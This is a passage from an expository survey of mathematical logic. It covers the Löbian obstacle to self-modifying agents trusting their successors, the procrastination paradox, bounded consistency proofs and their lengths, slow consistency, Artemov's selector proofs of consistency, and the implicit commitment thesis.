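- No program can list a sequence of consistent theories, each including PA and having axioms that a program can list, such that PA proves the single statement "for all x, Tₓ proves Con(Tₓ₊₁)".

So every agent in an infinite line can trust the next agent's theory to be consistent, but PA cannot prove that this holds for the whole line. As before, a separate proof for each n does not guarantee a single proof for all n.

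*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) gives a short proof of the second part for theories that need only include a weak arithmetic called EA. It works by dropping the first theory and showing that the remaining sequence has the same properties. We can adapt the idea to PA. Suppose PA proves the general statement, and also that every theory in the sequence includes PA. Let D be the sentence "some Tₓ is consistent", and reason in PA + D. Take an x for which Tₓ is consistent. Tₓ proves Con(Tₓ₊₁), so it proves D. Tₓ also includes PA, so it proves everything that PA + D proves. Since Tₓ is consistent, PA + D is consistent too.

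We have just proved the consistency of PA + D within PA + D. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + D is inconsistent, so PA proves that no Tₓ is consistent. T₀ includes PA, so T₀ proves that T₁ is inconsistent. But T₀ also proves Con(T₁), so T₀ is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

### A sequence guarded by set theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two constructions in which trust continues indefinitely. The first is a descending sequence of theories, written T₋ₙ. Łełyk and Walsh present a sequence of very similar form, due to Albert Visser, in which every theory Tₙ includes the same weak theory of arithmetic. If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF, then Tₙ is the weak theory plus uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. Otherwise, Tₙ is only the weak theory. The diagonal lemma allows the definition of each theory to refer to the next.

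If ZF is consistent, the signal never comes, and every Tₙ has reflection for its successor, Tₙ₊₁. An agent using Tₙ can then accept whatever an agent using Tₙ₊₁ proves, which is a much stronger form of trust than believing that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The theories are consistent if ZF is. ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent, because in that case the signal comes at some stage, the sequence of reflection axioms ends there, and T₀ is only a finite stack of reflection over weak arithmetic, which ZF proves consistent. Equivalently, ZF proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZF could prove that by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out if ZF is consistent, so T₀ is consistent. T₀ proves Con(T₁), and a consistent theory proves no false statement of this simple kind,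 so T₁ is consistent too. The same argument applies to each later theory in turn.

However, these theories are unsound. To see why, call a theory 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for all x there is a y such that …", where a calculation can check the last part. Reflection for a theory implies that the theory is 2-consistent. Let E be the sentence "ZF is consistent and some Tₓ is 2-consistent", and reason in the weak theory plus E. Since Tₓ is 2-consistent, we can add the true sentence Con(ZF) to it without contradiction. Tₓ also proves that Tₓ₊₁ is 2-consistent, so Tₓ + Con(ZF) proves E. The weak theory plus E therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

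The weak theory therefore proves "if ZF is consistent, no Tₓ is 2-consistent". But each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent, so each Tₙ also proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent using one of these theories trusts its successors but believes that this trust will end after finitely many generations, when the contradiction is found. If ZF is consistent, the number of that last generation is non-standard, and no actual agent ever reaches it.

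Visser's sequence has this flaw because it provides so much trust. Sequences that provide less trust can do better. The limit depends on how many alternations of "for all" and "there exists" the trusted claims contain.

| What each theory proves about the next | Can a program list such a sequence? |
| --- | --- |
| It is consistent | Yes, and all the theories can be sound |
| Its theorems of the form "for all x there is a y" are true | Yes, with theories whose own theorems of this form are true |
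| It is 2-consistent | No, if the theories are themselves 2-consistent |

Pakhomov and Walsh proved the results in the second and third rows. Their sequence for the second row uses a countdown from a non-standard number p, and subtracting 1, 2, 3 and so on from p never reaches zero. The nth theory includes the claim that a certain fragment of PA has a proof, with code p, of a false statement, and that one can repeat reflection p − n times. No ordinary number codes such a proof, so the claim is false, but it implies no false sentence of the form "for all x there is a y".

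The third row is stricter than the second half of the Friedman–Smoryński–Solovay theorem, because it rules out the sequence even if there is no general proof that each theory proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh show that it does not rule out some sequences that no program can list, depending on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic. An agent that has to compute which theory to give its successor cannot use these sequences.

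All the known descending sequences look contrived. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) discusses how the theories that mathematicians work with in practice seem to be ordered by consistency strength, with no infinite descent. An agent's designer would therefore have to give the agent a theory built for trusting successors.

### A single theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. A simple version adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number, and an axiom for every formula φ(x): if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1). An agent using the theory can therefore trust its theorems, but only after replacing κ with κ − 1.

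If PA is sound, induction on κ shows that the new axioms are true whatever natural number κ stands for. They hold trivially when κ is 0. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then every theorem is true when κ is n, so if the theory proves φ(κ), φ(n) holds, which is the axiom for φ when κ is n + 1. The theory is therefore consistent. It cannot prove κ > 0, because its axioms also hold when κ is 0. If we added κ > 0 as an axiom and let the box refer to the enlarged theory, that theory would prove □φ → φ for every φ that does not contain κ, and so would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

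Suppose the goal is to keep the world safe, and the agent at step t may act only if the theory proves that its action keeps the world safe from step t through step t + κ. A successor at step t + 1 will act only on a proof that its action keeps the world safe through step t + 1 + κ. Lowering κ by one turns the successor's guarantee into safety through step t + κ, as the first agent requires. If κ is 0, the first agent only has to check step t. The first agent can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and rule, and that successor can do the same. Because the theorems hold for every value of κ, the world is safe at every step.

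With this method, the agent can only partly trust its successor's mathematics. If the successor proves a theorem φ that does not mention κ, the agent can conclude only "if κ > 0, then φ". The method works for safety because the agent can state that goal with a horizon that shrinks as κ does.

### The procrastination paradox

Trust in successors also creates a problem, which Yudkowsky described in a separate note in 2013. At each step 0, 1, 2, … one agent can press a button. Someone must press it eventually, but it does not matter when. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

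Suppose an agent trusts proofs made by the next one. It reasons that the next agent will either press the button or leave it alone because it has proved that a later agent will press it. Since the present agent trusts that proof, it concludes that a later agent will press the button in either case, and leaves the button alone. Every agent reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In the paper's model, naive designs either let the agent put off pressing a button forever or run into the Löbian obstacle. The delay results from false theorems, because a theory that proved its own soundness would prove every statement, including that the button will be pressed.

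Giving each agent a different theory does not remove the problem. Suppose the agent at step n uses Tₙ, and each theory has reflection for the next. Let X(n) be the sentence "some agent after step n presses the button", and suppose the agent at step n presses exactly when Tₙ does not prove X(n). Then Tₙ proves X(n) by cases. If the agent at step n + 1 presses, X(n) is true. If it does not, Tₙ₊₁ proves X(n + 1), so X(n + 1) is true by reflection, and X(n) follows. Every Tₙ therefore proves X(n), so no agent presses and all these theorems are false.

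This argument also proves the negative result in the third row of the table. X(n) is the statement that there is a later step at which no proof exists, so it has the form "there is an x such that for all y …". For theories of this kind, 2-consistency is equivalent to the truth of all theorems of that form. If each theory proves the 2-consistency of the next, then each one proves X(n). Since X(n) is false, none of the theories is 2-consistent.

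The agents that use κ avoid the delay if we state the goal as "someone presses the button between step t and step t + κ". The theory allows κ to be 0, so the agent at step t cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, and it presses at once. A known last step also helps, because the agent at that step cannot leave the task to a successor. A third option is to make pressing later worse than pressing now. These remedies change the goal or the world, and none lets the agents trust each other's proofs without restriction.

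### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver addresses the problem by changing what permits an agent to act. His theory proves that its theorems are assertible, but it lacks release, the step from "φ is assertible" to φ, so these proofs don't help an agent that may act only on truths. He therefore adds what he calls the box rule, under which "φ is assertible" permits any action that φ permits.

He first applies the rule to a machine that is allowed to perform some action once it has established φ. The machine might learn from a reliable assistant that φ has a proof, or it might prove that φ has a proof too long to write out. In either case the Löbian obstacle prevents it from concluding φ. We could let □φ permit whatever φ permits, but this repair fails in two further cases.

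In one case, the machine proves "φ or □φ". Either half would permit the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either one alone. In the other case, the permission depends on "for all n, φ(n)", and the machine has proved only "for every n, φ(n) is provable". No consistent theory that includes PA and has listable axioms can always infer "for all n, φ(n)" from "for every n, φ(n) is provable". Any such theory proves that for every number g, it can prove that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. If g is not such a code, a calculation confirms it, and if g is one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. Inferring "no g codes a proof of 0 = 1" from this would give the theory a proof of its own consistency.

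The machine also cannot ignore all the boxes in a theorem when it looks for permission. PA proves □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1), meaning that PA is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency. Removing the boxes gives Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which is equivalent to the claim that PA is inconsistent.

The box rule handles all these cases. In Weaver's theory every provable sentence is assertible, so a proof that φ is provable permits whatever φ permits. If "φ or □φ" holds, φ is assertible, either by the capture axiom if φ holds or because it is provable if □φ holds. If φ(n) is assertible for every n, his axioms make "for all n, φ(n)" assertible.

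The rule is safe for arithmetical permissions if the starting arithmetic is sound. The extended theory then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on. Consistency is not enough, because if we start from PA + ¬Con(PA), the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore assertible. The box rule would then permit any action that depends on 0 = 1. Whoever builds the machine therefore still needs to believe that the starting arithmetic is sound, even though the machine can act without proving it.

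Weaver finds it much harder to justify a successor that acts on its own, because the first agent must approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. One option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

For the case where the successor must act, he introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent may take an action if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that the goal holds with "it is assertible that" repeated κ₁ times in front of it. The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions. Suppose the first agent can prove that the second, once built, will take some action, and will take it only if it has found the required proof. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, so it is assertible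 that the second agent's action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over. By capture, it is also assertible that the second agent takes the action. Together these make the goal assertible κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ times over, so the first agent may build the second. The second may build a third in the same way.

Any finite number of the new axioms hold for suitable ordinary numbers, so adding them does not create a contradiction. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all of them, because such numbers would have to decrease forever. Weaver assumes without proof that versions of his main theorems still hold for the enlarged theory. He calls both his solution and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions nonstandard, and thinks the problem as posed is unlikely to have a standard solution. The first agent proves that the goal is assertible many times over, but without release it cannot conclude that the goal will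 be achieved.

### Can trust stay outside the logic?

Another response is that the obstacle is not real. Any agent that acts on theorems must already assume that they are true of its environment. This assumption connects the formulas of the agent's logic, L, to things in the world. L cannot fully state this connection, so it is unsurprising that L doesn't prove the assumption. But the assumption applies equally to all proofs in L, whatever their source. On this view, an agent can trust a successor's proofs for the same reason that it trusts its own, without adding the assumption to L as an axiom.

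The objection to this view is that it describes the same kind of agent. If the outside belief does not affect the agent's actions, the agent is the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, and it still fails to build its successor. If the belief does affect them, the agent follows a larger set of standards, L′, which consists of L and the belief that L is sound. A successor with the same design also follows L′. The belief that L is sound does not imply that L′ is sound, so the first agent has no grounds for trusting a successor like itself. Adding the belief that L′ is sound produces a still larger set of standards with the same problem, and a set that included a belief in its own soundness would again be subject to Löb's theorem.

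The objection relies on a distinction between the standards an agent acts on and the standards it would endorse if asked. An agent that acts on a sufficiently strong formal theory can endorse only weaker theories, so it must act on standards that it cannot endorse.

Defenders of the proposal answer that if the successor acts only on valid proofs in L, the first agent needs to trust only L, whatever else the successor believes. This works for one successor but not for a second. The first agent uses L′ to justify building a successor that acts on L. That successor would need more than a proof in L to justify building another agent that acts on L, but it can act only on proofs in L. If we lift this restriction, the first agent's trust in L no longer covers everything the successor might do. The proposal therefore amounts to a stack of two theories.

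The proposal is more promising if the outside belief is not part of any logic. A system that learns from experience could use L as a tool, notice that conclusions drawn from L have been reliable, and let a successor use L for that reason. The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that require a proof that L is sound before they act, and this system would not need one.

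## Proving consistency one bound at a time

By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory T that includes PA cannot prove Con(T). But for every particular n, it proves Con(T)(n), the statement that no proof in T with n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction.

These bounded claims are enough for some of the agents in the last section. Suppose agent A uses PA and wants to build B, which prints a number only after finding a PA proof of at most a million symbols that the number is prime. If B printed a composite number, there would also be a PA proof, by multiplying its factors, that the number is not prime. Combining the two proofs would give a proof of a contradiction, and A can calculate a limit on its length. A can therefore approve of B once it has proved Con(PA)(n) with n equal to that limit. Whether this is practical depends on how long the proofs of Con(PA)(n) are.

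### Checking every candidate

Only finitely many strings have n or fewer symbols. A program can write out each one, check whether it is a proof in T, and check whether it ends in 0 = 1. If T is consistent, no string passes both checks, and the program can turn the record of its search into a formal proof in T of Con(T)(n). The proof needs only enough arithmetic to follow a calculation, so even someone who doubts most of T's axioms can accept the result.

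The number of strings of n symbols grows exponentially with n. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are more than 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and few interesting proofs are that short.

The fact that T proves Con(T)(n) for every n is no evidence that T is consistent. Grobner (2026) points out in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that an inconsistent T also proves every Con(T)(n), because it proves everything. A proof of Con(T)(n) can reassure a doubter only if it relies on assumptions the doubter accepts.

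### Truth for short formulas

A much shorter proof of Con(T)(n) argues that T is consistent because its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is not true. T cannot apply this argument to all proofs at once, because no formula defines truth for every sentence. But a proof with n symbols contains only formulas with fewer than n quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), so a partial truth definition, which covers formulas up to a fixed complexity, is enough.

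In PA, we can build these definitions in stages. Tr₀ defines truth for formulas without quantifiers, which we can decide by calculation once the variables have values. Given Trₖ, we define Trₖ₊₁ by the usual rules: "there is an x such that φ" is true if φ is true under Trₖ for some value of x, and "for all x, φ" is true if φ is true under Trₖ for every value of x.

PA then proves Con(PA)(n) in five steps:

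1. It proves that Trₙ obeys the usual rules for truth. For example, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ are both true.
2. It proves that every axiom with n or fewer symbols is true. One induction axiom, applied to the property "φ is true of x according to Trₙ", covers induction for every φ within the limit.
3. It proves that the rules of logic lead only from true formulas to true formulas.
4. By induction on the number of lines, it concludes that every line of a proof with n or fewer symbols is true.
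5. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, so no such proof ends in 0 = 1.

If the definition of each level used the level below it twice, the formula would double in length at every stage, and the method would save little. We can avoid this by rewriting each definition so that it uses the level below only once. The whole proof then has polynomial length, meaning at most a constant times some fixed power of n.

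The induction axiom in step 2 is too complex for Trₙ to cover. The proofs therefore need induction for increasingly complex formulas as n grows, so they do not combine into one proof of Con(PA).

### How long the proofs must be

Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that proofs of Con(T)(n) cannot be very short and asked whether they can have polynomial length. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1986 that they can for many theories. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2017) reviews these results, where a proof's length is its total number of symbols.

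| Length of T's shortest proof of Con(T)(n) | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| At least n^ε, for some ε > 0 that depends on T | T is consistent, includes a certain weak arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise in polynomial time |
| At most polynomial in n | T also has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of its objects, or has axiom schemas of a suitable form, as PA and ZF do |
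| At least about n/(log n)² and at most a constant times n | T has finitely many axioms and can code sequences, and its proofs may introduce a name for an object once they have shown that it exists |

The proof of the lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G(n) that amounts to "G(n) has no T-proof with n or fewer symbols". If G(n) had such a proof, T could also prove that the proof exists, which would refute G(n) and make T inconsistent. The refutation's length would be polynomial in n, so the contradiction would have at most about nᶜ symbols for some fixed c. Therefore, if T is consistent, G(n) has no proof with n or fewer symbols.

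T can formalize this reasoning, so it has a short proof that Con(T)(nᶜ) implies G(n). If T could prove Con(T)(nᶜ) in far fewer than n symbols, it could also prove G(n) in n or fewer, which is impossible. If m = nᶜ, a proof of Con(T)(m) therefore needs roughly m^(1/c) symbols.

Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. Suppose T had a proof of Con(T) with a million symbols. Substituting n into the general statement would then give a proof of Con(T)(n). Written in binary, n has about log₂ n digits, so the new proof would have about a million symbols plus a small multiple of log n. For large enough n this is less than n^ε, however small ε is, which contradicts the lower bound. The same argument works for a proof of Con(T) of any length, so T does not prove Con(T).

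### Short proofs about stronger theories

T can also prove bounded consistency claims about theories stronger than itself. If T + Con(T) is consistent, T proves Con(T + Con(T))(n) for every n by checking every candidate proof. The shorter route fails because T would have to prove that the extra axiom, Con(T), is true. In 1986 Pudlák asked whether T has polynomial-length proofs of these claims anyway, and conjectured that it does not. The question was still open when Freund and Pakhomov discussed it in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017).

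A proof of the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether a theory has a contradiction with n or fewer symbols is such a question, since the contradiction is the certificate. If P equalled NP, every "no" would also have a short certificate. We could then build a theory S whose axioms are true bounded consistency claims, each written with its certificate so that a program can recognise it. S would have polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for every consistent theory, including S + Con(S), so the conjecture would be false.

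Pudlák gives a reason for choosing T + Con(T) as the threshold. If every theory had polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for the theory one step stronger, every theory would also have them for the theory any fixed number of steps stronger.

The conjecture also implies that some theories have no polynomial-length proofs of their own bounded consistency. Suppose S has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of a stronger theory T, and suppose we enlarge S by adding, for every number N, the axiom "N does not code a contradiction in T". A polynomial-length proof in the enlarged theory can use only a limited number of the new axioms, and S can already prove each of those by a short calculation. So if the enlarged theory had polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency, S would have them too, and could use them to get short proofs of T's bounded consistency,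 contrary to the assumption. The upper bound in the table does not apply to the enlarged theory, because it has infinitely many axioms that do not fit a suitable schema.

These lengths matter to someone who doubts PA. Chow imagines a sceptic who accepts only a weak system and wants to know whether a search for a contradiction in PA is worthwhile. A proof of Con(PA)(n) in the weak system, with n near the limit of what anyone could write down, would persuade her that the search is pointless. But Pudlák and others conjecture that the lengths of such proofs in weak systems grow faster than any polynomial in n. In that case, any proof short enough to show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. PA's own polynomial-length proofs do not help her, because they use the induction axioms she doubts.

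### Slow consistency

T does have polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for some theories stronger than T. Pavel Hrubeš proved this for cases where S is a theory that has finitely many axioms and can code sequences, and T is any theory of the kind in the table and includes S. He showed that there is then a true sentence φ that T cannot prove, but for which S has polynomial-length proofs of Con(S + φ)(n). The sentence φ is artificial, because he built it with a self-referential trick like Rosser's.

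Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example in slow consistency, a notion due to Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann. It uses a function F that grows extremely fast. Let F₀(n) be n + 1, and let Fₖ₊₁(n) be the result of starting with n and applying Fₖ n + 1 times. Then F₁(n) = 2n + 1 and F₂(2) = 23, while F₃(2) has about 121 million digits. The construction continues through infinite ordinals, and F is the function at the ordinal ε₀. This is the first level at which PA cannot prove that the function has a value for every n, although PA does prove, for each particular n, that F(n) has a value.

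The slow consistency of PA, written Con\*(PA), is the claim that for every x, if F(x) has a value, then the fragment of PA with induction only for formulas of complexity x is consistent. F(x) always has a value, so Con\*(PA) is true exactly when Con(PA) is. But PA cannot prove that F(x) always has a value, so Con\*(PA) is a weaker axiom than Con(PA). PA does not prove Con\*(PA), and PA + Con\*(PA) does not prove Con(PA). We can also think of Con\*(PA) as the ordinary consistency statement for a very slow listing of PA's axioms, in which induction for formulas of complexity n appears only at step F(n).

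Freund and Pakhomov proved that PA has polynomial-length proofs of Con(PA + Con\*(PA))(n). They first showed that PA proves the single statement that for every x, if F(x) has a value, then PA + Con\*(PA) has no contradiction with x or fewer symbols. They then gave polynomial-length proofs in PA that F(n) has a value. These proofs use induction along ordinals below ε₀ instead of calculating F(n), which is far too large.

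This method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture, because PA does not prove the general statement if we replace the slow consistency statement Con\*(PA) with Con(PA). Con(PA) is also much stronger, and we must add slow consistency to PA ε₀ times to reach its strength.

### Selector proofs

A single program can produce PA's proofs for every bound, and PA can prove that this program always works. Artemov (2020) argued in *The Provability of Consistency* that PA thereby proves its own consistency. He has since restated the claim, and in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) he rejects the usual view that Gödel's theorem makes such a proof impossible.

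His argument uses what he calls selector proofs. A selector proof in T of a series of sentences F₀, F₁, F₂, … has two parts:

- The selector is a computable function s that takes each n to the code of a T-proof of Fₙ.
- The verifier is a single T-proof that, for every x, s(x) codes a proof of Fₓ.

Artemov requires the selector to be primitive recursive, which means a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before each loop starts.

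Mathematicians already use selector proofs, though not by that name. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. PA can express this only with a separate sentence for each formula φ. The textbook proof is a recipe that works for any φ by applying ordinary induction to "φ holds of every number below x". This recipe is a selector, and PA can verify that it always succeeds.

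For consistency, Artemov uses the series "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. Each sentence follows from Con(PA)(n) for a large enough n. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, describes a selector that builds a proof for each number d as follows:

1. Decode d. If it does not code a proof in PA, prove this by calculation.
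2. If it does, find a level n high enough to cover every formula in that proof, and write down Trₙ.
3. Prove each line φ by copying the proof up to that point. PA proves that φ is equivalent to "φ is true according to Trₙ", so conclude that each line is true in this sense.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, and conclude that 0 = 1 is not one of the lines.

PA proves that this procedure always works, so it proves "for every x, PA proves that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Con(PA) is the same statement without the words "PA proves that".

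The theory T_ω from the last section, which combines the axioms of every Tₖ, gives a simpler example. Any proof in T_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some Tₖ. Con(Tₖ) is an axiom of T_ω, so T_ω proves that this particular proof does not end in 0 = 1. T_ω therefore contains a selector proof of its own consistency, although it cannot prove Con(T_ω).

Selector proofs add no theorems to PA. If PA has a selector proof of a series, then for each n it proves that the number s(n) codes a proof of Fₙ, and from this it can derive Fₙ. This works because, for any particular number m, PA proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ". If m does code a proof of φ, PA proves φ. If it does not, PA can refute the "if" part by calculation. Löb's theorem applies to a different statement, "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ".

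### Which proofs Gödel's theorem rules out

Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov in 2019 exactly which consistency proofs the second theorem rules out. In *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Artemov answers that it rules out the compact ones. A selector proof is compact if PA can verify that all the proofs the selector produces use axioms from one finite set.

The answer relies on a lemma in Gadsby (2025), *Properties of Selector Proofs*. PA proves uniform reflection for every finite set W of its own axioms, so it can pass from "for every x, W proves F(x)" to "for every x, F(x)". A compact selector proof of PA's consistency would therefore give an ordinary proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov's selector is not compact, because it needs stronger induction axioms as the formulas in the given proof become more complex.

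### Does Con(PA) say too much?

Artemov argues that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than what David Hilbert meant by consistency. Hilbert took a general statement about numbers to be a claim about any given numeral. On that reading, PA's consistency is the claim that no numeral codes a proof of a contradiction. Con(PA) instead quantifies over all x, which also covers the non-standard numbers that, in some models of PA, satisfy "x codes a proof of 0 = 1" without coding any finite proof.

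Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is strictly stronger than PA's consistency. Adding Con(PA) to PA gives a stronger theory, while adding the series gives nothing new, since PA already proves every sentence in it. He calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to infer from the unprovability of Con(PA) that PA's consistency is also unprovable.

The comparison is mathematically correct, but it does not show that a consistency proof should establish the series. If ZF is consistent, PA can also prove by calculation, for each n, that n does not code a contradiction in ZF, so adding this series to PA gives nothing new either. Yet Artemov agrees that PA cannot prove ZF's consistency, even by a selector proof. The important part of his proof must therefore be the verifier, which is a single sentence that begins with "for all x", just as Con(PA) does.

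The point about non-standard numbers also applies to every general theorem of arithmetic. In a non-standard model, "for every number there is a larger prime" covers non-standard numbers too, but we do not usually say that PA's version of this theorem means something different from Euclid's. In the ordinary natural numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly when every sentence in Artemov's series is true.

### A test for decidable properties

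Gadsby's results show how much a verifier establishes. Let F be a decidable property, meaning one that a program can check for each number, and let S be a base theory of arithmetic that T includes. The verifier's proof is carried out in S, which may be weaker than T. Then T has a selector proof that all numbers have F exactly when S proves

Con(T) → ∀x F(x).

To see why, suppose that S proves "for every x, T proves F(x)", and reason in S. Assume that T is consistent. If some x did not have F, T could prove this by calculation. But T also proves F(x), so T would be inconsistent. Therefore every x has F.

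Suppose instead that S proves the implication, and take any x. If x has F, T can prove this by calculation. If x does not have F, then by the implication T is inconsistent, so T proves every sentence, including F(x). In both cases T has a proof of F(x), and the selector only has to search for it. Gadsby allows any selector that S can prove always finishes, including one that searches this way.

Let W be a theory, and let F(x) be "x does not code a contradiction in W". By the equivalence, T has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when S proves Con(T) → Con(W). Gadsby credits this result to Ignjatović, whose work on Hilbert's programme appeared in 1994. The table shows what it implies in several cases, assuming the theories named are consistent and S is PA or a suitable weaker theory.

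| T | W | Does T have a selector proof of W's consistency? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any T | T | Yes, because Con(T) → Con(T) is a truth of logic |
| PA | PA + Con\*(PA) | Yes, by Freund and Pakhomov's work |
| Any T | T + Con(T) | No |
| PA | ZF | No |

In the third row, suppose S proved that Con(T) implies Con(T + Con(T)). Since T + Con(T) includes S and has Con(T) as an axiom, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out this limit for PA to Artemov in February 2019. A selector proof that selector proofs exist does not avoid the limit, because Gadsby shows that repeating the method proves nothing new. The fourth row fails for the same reason, since ZF proves Con(PA) and would therefore prove Con(ZF).

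A selector proof of consistency is thus a relative consistency proof, showing that W is consistent if T is. This can be informative when W is stronger than T, as with slow consistency. When W is T, the proof shows only that T is consistent if T is consistent. Even PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency, has a selector proof of its own consistency.

The equivalence does not extend to all properties. Gadsby shows that no set of extra axioms can replace Con(T) in it if the property may be any claim that some number passes a decidable test. One such claim is "F(n) has a value", where F is the fast-growing function above, and PA has a selector proof that it holds for every n.

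### What a doubter gains

Artemov accepts that some selector proofs of the series are not proofs of consistency. His example is a selector that checks whether d codes a proof of 0 = 1. If d does not, the selector turns the calculation into a proof of that fact. If d does, the selector uses the contradiction to derive the false claim that d does not code a proof of 0 = 1. This satisfies the definition of a selector proof, but the second case gives no reason to believe that d is free of contradictions.

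He therefore requires the selector to come from what he calls a "contentual" proof, an ordinary mathematical argument that explains why a given derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. The formal version is then a check that the argument uses nothing beyond PA. One objection is that this requirement depends on informal judgement. Artemov replies that logicians also rely on it when they reject Rosser's predicate as a way of expressing consistency.

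Grobner makes the requirement more precise. The selector must find the finite set of axioms used in d, give a T-proof that this set is consistent, and infer that d is not a contradiction. PA, ZF, and their extensions in the same language have selectors of this kind. Grobner also observes that Pudlák's 1986 work already contained much of the technical content, since it gives short proofs of the bounded claims and so, implicitly, a way to produce proofs for individual codes.

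The requirement rules out the selector that exploits a contradiction, but an inconsistent theory can still meet Grobner's version of it. Artemov gives the truth-based construction for every theory in the language of arithmetic that includes PA. Let T be PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1, and let d be the one-line proof consisting of that axiom. T proves 0 = 1, so it proves that this line is true according to Trₙ. It also proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, and therefore that 0 = 1 does not occur in d. This last claim is false, but its proof is correct in T, and PA can verify that the selector always produces a correct T-proof. Someone who receives only the selector and the verifier therefore cannot tell whether T is consistent.

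Artemov can answer that the contentual argument fails for this T because one of its axioms is false. But to judge that the argument succeeds for PA, we have to accept PA's axioms, including induction for formulas of every complexity, and these are what a person who doubts PA questions. Artemov grants that the value of the proof depends on how much we already trust the theory. He claims that someone who trusts PA can establish its consistency without adopting any new principles.

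Even this person gains little from the formal proof. For any particular derivation, the selector gives a proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, but reading the last line is quicker. To be assured about derivations nobody has found yet, the person must go from "for every x, PA proves that x does not code a contradiction" to "for every x, x does not code a contradiction". PA proves the first statement, and the second is Con(PA), so PA cannot prove that this step is valid.

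The same gap affects a use that Artemov proposes for his result. Suppose PA proves that every number has some decidable property, and we want to be sure that a particular number n has it. If n lacked the property, PA would prove a contradiction, and that proof would have some code k. Artemov says that the selector rules this out by giving a PA-proof that k does not code a contradiction. But if k did exist, PA would be inconsistent and would prove every sentence, so the selector's proof would not rule k out.

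Artemov's result does not remove the Löbian obstacle, although he also suggests that it removes a logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. Suppose agent A wants to build a version of B with no limit on the length of its proofs, and needs to prove in advance that B will never print a composite number. From a selector proof, A learns that, for each possible proof, PA proves that it does not derive a contradiction, but A cannot turn this into the general claim it needs. If B's proofs have a length limit, A can use an ordinary proof of Con(PA)(n) and does not need a selector. A reasoner that assigns probabilities can also come to believe such bounded claims before proving them, as logical inductors do.

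## Whether accepting a theory commits one to its consistency

Most people who rely on PA also believe that it is consistent, although PA does not prove Con(PA). It would be odd to accept every theorem of a theory and yet suspect that two of them contradict each other. In 2014 the philosopher Walter Dean coined the term "implicit commitment thesis" for the claim that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory T is thereby committed to further statements in the same language that do not follow from those axioms, typically Con(T) and the reflection principles for T. If the thesis is right, a reasoner that accepts T may add these statements without new evidence for them. Dean argued against the thesis.

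Much depends on what "accept" means. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) takes full acceptance of a theory to include fully believing its axioms and relying on it, for example when designing a bridge. Someone who uses PA only until a contradiction turns up accepts it in a weaker sense, and the thesis that accepting a theory commits one to its consistency does not apply to that sense.

### An argument from certainty

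The usual argument for T's soundness starts from the truth of its axioms. This requires a notion of truth that T lacks, so the commitment would come from T and a theory of truth together. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, tries to do without this notion. Brauer's argument covers theories whose axioms are mathematically certain, meaning there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. Brauer's example is Q, which is PA without induction. A philosopher's doubt that numbers exist is not a mathematical ground for doubting Q.

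For any sentence φ, the argument runs as follows:

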